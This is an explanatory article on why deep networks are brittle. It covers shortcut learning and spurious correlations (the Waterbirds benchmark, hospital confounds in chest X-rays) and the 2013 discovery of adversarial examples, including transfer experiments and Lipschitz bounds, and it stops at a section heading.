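# Why deep networks are brittle: accidental correlations, small perturbations and noise

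## Deep networks and what it means for one to be brittle

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cow", through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rule by adjusting the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until its outputs match a large collection of labelled examples. Deep networks recognise objects, transcribe speech and write text, sometimes better than people do. They can also be brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply when the input, or the source of the inputs, changes in a way that should not affect the right answer.

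Most research on brittleness concerns two failures. In the first, a network relies on an accidental correlation (most papers say "spurious correlation"), which is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but isn't part of the intended task. The standard example is a network that relies on the grass in the background to recognize a cow. In the second, someone deliberately makes a small change to an input that causes the network to get it wrong, even though the right answer hasn't changed. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the first ones for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers still disagree about how far the two failures share a cause.

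### Images, losses and gradients

Inside a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A colour picture needs three numbers per pixel. Such a list is a vector, written x, and we can think of the greyscale picture's vector as a point in a space of 784 dimensions.

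A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed set. A deep network does this by computing a probability for every label and returning the most probable one. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on one example. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the network puts 0.9 on the right answer, the loss is about 0.11. If it puts 0.01 there, the loss is about 4.6. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the N training examples small:

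minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ loss(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ. The search uses the gradient. Nudge one parameter upward and the loss rises or falls at some rate; the gradient is the list of those rates, one for each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, since going through the whole collection every time would be slow.

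The formula contains only an average loss, with no term specifying which part of the picture the answer should depend on. The calculus used in training can also be applied to the image. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), presents an attack as training in reverse. The attacker holds the parameters fixed, computes how the loss varies with each pixel, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

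This research repeatedly uses three image collections. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges document in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including 10,000 for testing, according to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. The commonly used part of ImageNet is much bigger, with more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). ImageNet became the standard benchmark through a yearly contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

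### What a test set can miss

People normally test a network by splitting the data at random, training on one part and counting the mistakes on the other. This catches memorisation, because a network that had only stored its training images would do badly on new ones. But a random split also makes the test images the same kind as the training images, including any quirks.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three also work on the test set, which had the same layout. The network did very well on that test, but its accuracy fell to the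 level of guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had been using position. It had learned a shortcut, which is a decision rule that relies on an accidental correlation and works only while the correlation holds.

The argument also holds outside toy examples. Suppose a cue and a label agree in every image that some source produces. A rule that uses the cue and a rule that uses the object give the same answer on all of those images, so they get the same score. More test images from that source would measure the score more precisely but wouldn't separate the rules. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, calculate that an error rate near 1% on 10,000 test images has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points either way. A million images would cut that margin to 0.02 points.

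If the cue matches the label in, say, 95% of images, the test set contains some evidence of whether the network relies on the cue, but average accuracy hides it. One remedy is to split the test data by label and cue (cows on grass, cows on sand, and so on) and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. This requires someone to have thought of the cue.

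The handwritten digits in MNIST came from two groups of writers. The US standards agency NIST first collected digits from Census Bureau staff. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) recounts that NIST then collected more from 500 high-school students in Maryland, to serve as a hard test on a new population. The original arrangement therefore had a built-in distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is used on. LeCun and colleagues thought that sensible conclusions required results that did not depend on which samples went into which set, so they mixed both groups of writers into the training and test sets. This was reasonable for comparing learning methods, but it meant that a good MNIST score did not show whether a network trained on clerks' handwriting could read teenagers' handwriting.

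Training can produce the wrong rule for two reasons. The first is that the cue sometimes carries information that the rest of the image lacks. Doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect, and their suspicion may draw on things the photograph doesn't show. A network then has to use the ink to get the best possible score on data from that clinic. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue for a second reason in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Often the image contains everything needed for the intended rule, but many other rules score equally well, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. In vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they found that networks with the same design and data, differing only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, had nearly equal test scores but behaved differently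 on tests built to probe them. Where they are right, a network can ignore the cue without losing any ordinary accuracy.

### Three things called accidental

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine-learning researchers rarely use the term that way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviews 287 papers and finds a causal definition in only 12. Far more often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104). Others did so because it does harm (80) or because a person wouldn't use it (53), and some gave several of these reasons. The term therefore covers at least three different situations.

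The simplest kind of accidental correlation is a fluke of a finite sample. Suppose there are ten training images and a thousand irrelevant on/off cues, each as random as a coin toss. Each cue has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels on all ten images, so at least one cue will probably match them all. This is ordinary overfitting. Testing on held-out data from the same source readily exposes such flukes, and collecting more training data makes them rarer.

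A correlation created by how the data were collected is harder to notice. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a bird collection in which a photographer's signature appears on the waterbirds and never on the landbirds. It distinguishes this from a correlation that also exists in the world, such as the water behind most waterbirds. Relying on either is equally risky for a network, since more data from the same source won't remove the correlation and both kinds can fail in use, on an unsigned photograph or a duck on a lawn. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, sorts such correlations by their cause. The label may produce the cue, a hidden third factor may influence both, or the way examples are selected for the dataset may link them. Its experiments keep the cue predictive throughout training and then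 reverse the correlation in the test data, which a random split would never do.

Other patterns do predict the label in new data but mean nothing to people. Geirhos and colleagues mention fine, high-frequency patterns in photographs that are almost invisible to the eye. Their link to the label is not a statistical accident, so a network that uses them is more accurate on new images too. This is dangerous because a person who can't see a pattern also can't see when someone has altered it. Researchers call a pattern a non-robust feature if a small change to the image can reverse the pattern's link to the label.

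No formula can separate these patterns from legitimate ones on its own. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute a as spuriously correlated with a label y when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. The shape of a cow passes that test just as grass does, so a person still has to decide which correlations belong to the task. The paper more usefully distinguishes the correlations in the data from the ones a model relies on. A model may rely on only some of the correlations available to it, so finding grass behind the cows does not prove that the network uses grass.

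### Measuring a small change

To study adversarial examples, researchers must define what it means to change an image "slightly". A perturbation is a change δ added to an image x, giving x + δ, and a norm measures the size of δ. Two common norms are the l2 norm and the l-infinity norm. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, ignoring its sign.

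In an image of four pixels, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) has an l2 norm of √0.04 = 0.2 and an l-infinity norm of 0.1. The perturbation (0.2, 0, 0, 0) has the same l2 norm but an l-infinity norm of 0.2. So an l2 limit allows a large change to a few pixels, while an l-infinity limit allows a small change to all of them. The gap between the two norms widens as the image gets larger. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.1 but an l2 norm of 2.8.

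An experiment's perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size it allows. A typical budget for colour images is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, or 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Results under different norms or budgets aren't directly comparable, and neither norm measures what people notice. Mądry and colleagues point out that small rotations and shifts fall outside these limits, though people still see a slightly rotated digit as the same digit.

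### Average case and worst case

There are two ways to ask whether a network tolerates changes within a budget. One can draw changes at random and measure the average loss, or one can look for the single most damaging change:

average case: the mean of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over random δ

worst case: the maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget

A network can withstand random noise and still fail when changes are chosen to fool it. Suppose one in a million permitted changes to a picture flips the network's answer. Random noise will almost never produce one of these changes, so the network appears robust, but a search using the gradient may find one in seconds. Szegedy and colleagues measured this gap on a small MNIST network. Random noise with a typical size of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the training images, while changes designed for that network, averaging 0.058 per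 pixel, made it misclassify all of them.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data and has no term for an adversary. Mądry and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are unsurprising, since this training does not optimise for resistance to them. This explains why ordinary training offers no protection, but not why such tiny changes are enough to change the network's output.

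Nobody can try every δ to find the worst case, so researchers report robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried within the budget. A better attack can lower that figure later.

Tests for accidental correlations can also measure either an average or a worst case. A test on cows at the beach averages accuracy over images from one shifted source. Worst-group accuracy is the average accuracy on the group where the network does worst. An adversarial attack picks the worst change for each image separately, which is why Geirhos and colleagues describe it as a test on worst-case data specific to one model.

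### Four meanings of "generalise"

People often ask how far these failures generalise, and the question has at least four parts.

An adversarial example might exploit a peculiarity of one network that comes from its random starting point. If it also fools a different network, researchers say that it transfers. Szegedy's group reported that a fair number of their examples transferred, even to networks trained on entirely separate images. For shortcuts, the random-seed experiments of D'Amour and colleagues suggest that different networks don't always pick up the same cue.

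Another question is whether weakness or strength under one kind of change carries over to others. A network that withstands every l-infinity change of 8/255 that anyone has tried could still fail on a blurred image, a rotated object or an unfamiliar background.

Image classification is also only one task. Speech recognisers, language models and robots take different inputs and produce different outputs, and text has no obvious equivalent of changing every pixel slightly. Human vision is relevant too, since people might share some of the weakness.

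It is unclear how well the classic results apply to more capable models, because many of the experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards, some with only a few hundred internal units. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that very large datasets still contain plenty of accidental correlations. But their claim is about data, and a more capable model trained on the same data might depend on those correlations less or find subtler ones.

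## The 2013 discovery of adversarial examples

In December 2013 Szegedy and colleagues, a group based mostly at Google and New York University, posted a short paper about two puzzling properties of deep networks. One concerned what the individual units in a network represent, and the other was the existence of adversarial examples. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, reports that the group wanted to know which features of a picture mattered to a network and was not studying security. The researchers looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

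The discovery conflicted with what most people in computer vision had assumed without much thought. They expected a good network to give the same label to every image very close to one it classifies correctly, because a tiny change to the pixels does not turn a car into something else. They thought the difficult images would be those far from the training examples, such as a familiar object seen from a new angle. The machine-learning conference that had accepted the paper made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024).

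### Searching for the smallest change

The method starts with an image x, which the network f classifies correctly, and a wrong label l of the researcher's choice. The task is to find the smallest perturbation r that produces that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r lies between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the l2 norm of the perturbation. The limit on the pixels ensures that the result is still a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, because the condition f(x + r) = l is all or nothing: it gives no hint about which way to move while the label is still the old one. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with the loss, which changes gradually:

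minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The first term penalises large changes. The second is small when the network puts a high probability on the wrong label l. To minimise the sum, the group used L-BFGS, a search method that takes better steps than plain gradient descent by using recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. "Box-constrained" L-BFGS keeps each variable within set limits, here 0 and 1.

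The number c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is very large, leaving the image alone gives the minimum, and the label stays correct. If c is close to zero, size hardly matters, and the search returns a change that alters the label but is larger than necessary. The researchers repeated the minimisation with different values of c to find one in between, where the change is only just large enough to alter the label.

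The paper describes this as a search for the smallest c that works. The wording seems to be reversed, because c multiplies the size of the change, so the largest working value gives the smallest perturbation. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, reimplemented the method with the constant multiplying the loss instead, which makes the smallest working value the right one. They started with a tiny constant and doubled it until the attack succeeded. Then they repeatedly tried the midpoint between a value that failed and a value that worked, until the two nearly met.

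The search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible perturbation, because a deep network's loss has many local minima and the search may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Perturbations even smaller than those Szegedy's group reported may therefore exist. The search is also slow, since every image needs a series of optimisations. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) soon introduced a fast gradient method that needs only one step.

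### Ostriches and digits

The best-known results came from AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs until AlexNet labelled every one "ostrich". They measured each change as the square root of the average squared change per pixel. Over 64 examples, this came to 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The researchers had to magnify the changes tenfold to make them visible in print. They state that they chose the published pictures at random.

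The researchers also attacked a much larger network, with about a billion parameters, that had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. A car detector built on top of it recognised ordinary pictures of cars but missed the altered ones. The researchers report that for every network and image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

The changes were larger on MNIST, where perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel (an l2 norm of about 1.7 for a 784-pixel image) reduced accuracy to 0%. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. When the group instead added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, compared with about 10% for guessing.

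The MNIST experiments also included classifiers with no hidden layers, which add up weighted pixel values for each digit. These were about as easy to fool as two small networks with hidden layers, requiring an average perturbation of 0.062 compared with 0.058 and 0.065, so depth cannot be the whole explanation. A strong penalty on large weights raised the required perturbation to 0.14, but the classifier's ordinary test error rose from 7.4% to 20%.

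### A parallel discovery in computer security

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, arrived at a similar method from an interest in spam filters and malware detectors, where real opponents try to get past the classifier. Researchers had known since 2004 that a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a simple linear filter. Biggio's group extended these attacks to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, by following the gradient of the classifier's score.

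Their main test was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might break the file. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. Small neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, largely because their scores were almost flat around many malicious files, which left the gradient-based search with no clear direction. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards legitimate ones, the search began to make progress. An attack may therefore fail because its search is weak, even if the classifier is not robust.

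Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that produced an error, while Biggio's looked for the most confident error within a fixed limit on the change. Biggio and Roli, who both worked on the 2013 security paper, argue that the smallest change is a good measure of sensitivity but a poor test of security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the first error. In the MNIST demonstration by Biggio's group, a classifier mistook a "3" for a "7", but the changes were easy to see. The new and surprising part of Szegedy's result was that nearly invisible changes could fool the best image classifiers of the day.

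Biggio's group also considered an attacker who does not know the detector's internals. This attacker collects 100 other files, labels them with the detector, trains a substitute on those labels, and attacks the substitute. The resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it.

### Do the examples fool other networks?

Szegedy and colleagues also tested transfer, to find out whether a network's weak points were accidents of its own training run.

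"Intriguing properties of neural networks" first tested whether adversarial images made for one model would also fool others. It used six MNIST classifiers, all trained on the same 60,000 images. Transfer was common but very uneven. Images made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors in one with two layers of 100, but only 6.6% in the other direction. The perturbations also differed in size depending on the model they were made for, which makes the figures hard to compare. Some of the apparent transfer was not real, because the linear classifier with the strongest weight penalty misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images, about as many as the 21% to 25% of the networks' adversarial images it got wrong.

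The six classifiers might have shared mistakes because they had learned from the same images. To check, the researchers split the training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained three networks. A small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and a large one, with layers of 123 and 456 units, learned from the first half. The third had the same design as the small one but learned from the second half. All three misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. The researchers then altered the test images to fool each network in turn and showed them to the other two. They repeated the test with every perturbation scaled up to 0.1 without changing its direction.

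| Test images altered to fool | Size of change | Errors: small network, first half | Errors: large network, first half | Errors: small network, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, first half | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Large network, first half | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Small network, second half | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
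| Small network, first half | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Large network, first half | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Small network, second half | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the adversarial examples transferred weakly between networks in almost every case. The exception was the small network's examples, which caused 26.2% errors in the large network trained on the same half of the data. Summaries usually contrast this figure with the 5.9% across halves, a real difference but not a typical one. In the reverse direction, the large network's examples caused only 6.25% errors in the small one, less than the 8.2% that examples from the network trained on the second half caused in both. The weak transfer is less surprising given how the researchers made the examples. Each perturbation is barely large enough to fool its own target,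 so a network that draws the line between two digits slightly further out will still classify the image correctly.

The pattern is much clearer at size 0.1. Transfer between networks trained on the same half of the data reached 96% and 98%, while transfer across halves ranged from 22% to 50%. Random noise of the same size never caused an error rate above 2.8%. Sharing training images mattered more than sharing a design. Images made for the small network trained on the first half fooled the large network trained on the same half 98% of the time, but fooled a network of the same small design trained on the other half only 43% of the time.

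A network trained on different images did roughly eight to eighteen times worse on the adversarial examples than on random noise, so overfitting to the 30,000 images each network saw can't explain these results on its own. But the large gap between same-half and cross-half transfer suggests that part of each perturbation does depend on the training sample. The experiment was also limited to three tiny networks, one training run each, and two halves of a single collection. Both halves contain the same sort of digits from the same sources, so the networks could have learned the same fragile patterns from different images. Researchers still debate why networks share weak points, and Szegedy's group did not claim to know.

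Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, later tested the role of overfitting by training a network on MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. As the perturbation budget ε grew, the network's errors on those images rose roughly in proportion to ε to the power 1.2. Networks trained on the correct labels followed nearly the same curve, and so did a linear classifier. The way errors grow with small perturbations therefore seems to depend little on whether a model has learned anything general.

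### How much a network can magnify a change

The group also tried to measure instability from the network's weights alone, without searching for adversarial images. A Lipschitz bound for a layer is a number L such that changing the layer's input by r never changes its output by more than L times the size of r. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant, and replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding a constant doesn't affect the difference between two outputs, and replacing negatives with zero can't increase it. So the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, is a Lipschitz bound for the layer.

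Because layers work in sequence, their bounds multiply. If the first layer can at most double a change and the second can at most triple it, together they can magnify it at most sixfold. For AlexNet's eight layers, Szegedy and colleagues list bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, which multiply to about 792,800.

A large product of the layers' bounds doesn't prove anything about adversarial examples. The network magnifies a change by the full product only if the change leaves each layer pointing in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, which may never happen. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a bound of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together don't magnify anything because the second undoes the first.

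Measurements suggest that such bounds are very loose for real networks. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the layers of AlexNet that extract features, measuring changes by their energy (the square of the norm). Their theoretical bound was about a thousand times larger than the greatest magnification they could find numerically, which was in turn about a thousand times larger than the magnification between actual ImageNet pictures. The last comparison is weak evidence about attacks, because nobody chose the difference between two photographs to mislead the network.

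A small Lipschitz bound would guarantee that small perturbations cannot change the network's chosen label. Suppose the correct label's score is 10 higher than the next highest score. If the whole network has a Lipschitz bound L, no perturbation with an l2 norm below 10/(√2·L) can close that gap. (The √2 is there because one score can fall while the other rises.) With L = 1, the guarantee covers perturbations up to a norm of about 7. With L = 792,800, it covers them only up to about 0.000009. Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single brightness step has a norm of about 0.004 on a 0 to 1 scale, so the guarantee would not cover even that change.

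Szegedy and colleagues stated this asymmetry clearly and suggested penalising large bounds during training. Others have tried to compute tighter bounds. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) showed that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. For its version of AlexNet, the paper reports a layer-by-layer bound of 36 million and a refined estimate of 5.45 million, which is still huge. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021), Avant and Morgansen obtained bounds that were orders of magnitude tighter by considering only inputs near a given image, where many units are certain to stay at zero and drop out of the calculation. The simple product was still arguably the most popular bound for large networks, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*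 (2025).

### Rare pockets or broad regions?

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to explain how a network can classify nearly all test images correctly when almost every one of them has an adversarial example very close to it. They guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable but occur everywhere, like the rational numbers. There is a rational number between any two numbers on a line, however close, yet a point chosen at random on the line has zero probability of being rational. Similarly, a test set would almost never contain an adversarial example, but a deliberate search near any test image would find one. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

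The comparison with fractions can't be literally true, because a network's scores change continuously with the image. If a wrong label has the highest score by some margin at one point, it also has the highest score in a small region around that point, whereas every neighbourhood of a fraction includes numbers that aren't fractions. These regions could still be minute, so the question is how big they are.

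Within a year, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy himself, rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in precisely located pockets. When they moved an MNIST digit steadily along one adversarial direction, the wrong answers formed long unbroken stretches. They also argued that pockets would make it hard to understand why the same examples fool different networks, since each network would need to have its pockets in the same places. They instead attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly.

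Tabacof and Valle used random noise to probe the size of adversarial regions. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added noise of varying strength, and checked whether the wrong label survived. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation to escape the adversarial region completely. The regions around the original images were even more stable. These results are consistent with adversarial regions being smaller or thinner than the regions around the original images, but not with their being isolated points.

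*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counted how many perturbations at right angles to one another could fool a small MNIST network. It found about 44 per image on average, of which about 25 also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The perturbations had an l2 norm of up to 5, about three times the size of Szegedy's. The result was weaker for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, with about 15 directions that fooled one network and only about two that also fooled a second one.

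The most detailed measurements come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the smallest change that produced a wrong label, then the smallest change at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The size of the change needed grew slowly and smoothly, and for an ordinarily trained network the changes were still hard to see. Changes in directions between these were mostly small too, but the researchers could count only those that produced a wrong label before a pixel hit its limit, which for the ordinary network was as few as 40%. They conclude that their results refute the idea that adversarial examples are isolated.

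They do not refute the other half of the 2013 guess. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so even if a broad region spans 50 of them, a small random change does no harm in a great many other directions.

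## How accidental correlations enter a network

A network that relies on an accidental correlation, or shortcut, can fail on an ordinary photograph, without an attacker searching for an adversarial example. These correlations arise when people collect the data. They photograph birds where the birds live and X-ray patients on the nearest scanner, so the background or the scanner can correlate with the label. The network learns to use that cue, which also improves its accuracy on a test set from the same collection. The failure appears only when someone uses the network where the cue and the label no longer correlate.

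### A thousand bird photographs

Suppose a researcher collects 500 photographs of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds to train a network to distinguish them. In 950 of the 1,000 photographs, the background matches the bird. Of the other 50, 25 show waterbirds on land and 25 show landbirds in front of water.

A network could classify birds by the background, calling every bird with water behind it a waterbird, or by the bill, feet and plumage. Some of the birds are small or blurred, so suppose that the rule based on the bird's features is right 93% of the time, whatever the background.

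| Group | Photographs | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 100% | 93% |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 100% | 93% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0% | 93% |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0% | 93% |
| All 1,000 photographs | 1,000 | 95% | 93% |
| New photographs, background independent of bird type | any number | 50% | 93% |

On a random test split, the background rule scores two percentage points higher, so anyone who chooses by average accuracy will choose it. But where either type of bird is equally likely to appear in front of either background, the rule does no better than chance.

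Worst-group accuracy, here the lowest of the four group accuracies in the table, reveals the problem in advance. It is 0% for the background rule and 93% for the bird rule. Accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest one, provided the kind of photographs within each group doesn't change. But worst-group accuracy is noisy when groups are small. In a group of 25 photographs, each mistake lowers accuracy by 4 points, and a rule that is right 93% of the time in the long run could easily score 88% or 100%.

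Using both cues wouldn't necessarily improve accuracy. If each cue gives a plain yes or no and they err independently, they disagree on about 113 of the 1,000 photographs. The background is right in about 66 of those and the bird in about 47, so the best policy is to follow the background every time, which again scores 95%. Real networks work with graded evidence, so a clear view of a duck's bill might outweigh a lawn. Still, learning the background rule from these data isn't a malfunction of training, because that rule is more accurate.

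### The Waterbirds benchmark

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this example into a real dataset, Waterbirds, by placing birds from one photo collection on backgrounds from another. In its 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images.

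ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group after being trained on Waterbirds in the usual way. It made no mistakes on the training images, even in the worst group. It had therefore fitted the 56 exceptions, perhaps by memorising each one, but what it learned from them did not carry over to new waterbirds on land.

When Sagawa's group stopped the same training early, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. These figures are close to the 95% and 0% that a pure background rule would give, which suggests that the network learned the background first and something about the birds later. But the background may not be the only cause of the low worst-group accuracy. If 56 images are about 5% of the waterbirds, then waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the collection, and a network that predicts "landbird" in unclear cases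 would also do badly on waterbirds on land.

The same experiment with photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to these failures, even for comparing networks. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on subsets of Waterbirds. As random subsets got smaller, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Networks trained on different selections of 10% of the images could have similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy.

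Network designs newer than ResNet-50 are more accurate but still rely on accidental correlations. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) compares networks trained on images of birds with random backgrounds to the same networks trained on a skewed version of the data, where at least 127 of every 128 backgrounds matched the bird. Both versions were tested on images whose backgrounds carried no information about the bird. The older VGG-11 had an error rate of 2.5% after training on random backgrounds and 25.3% after training on the skewed data. ConvNeXt-T, a design from 2022, was much more accurate in both conditions, but its error rate still rose more than tenfold, from 0.8% to 10.9%.

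### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Researchers deliberately built the skew into Waterbirds, but hospitals create the same situation unintentionally. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's images came mostly from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to move, and its criteria for labelling an image as pneumonia were also broader.

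The study measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Even the 0.931 overstates how well the network performs within either hospital. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The pooled score can exceed both because telling the hospitals apart raises it. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, yields 0.861.

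A network trained only to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would probably not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

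A network that can recognise the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
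|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The two columns rank the five networks in exactly opposite order, so someone choosing by the ordinary test would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana. When the hospitals have equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict pneumonia, and the gap between the columns nearly disappears. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column could partly be chance, but the gaps between the columns in the sets with unequal rates are too large for chance to explain.

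Using data from only one hospital does not remove the problem. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### COVID-19 and the limits of outside testing

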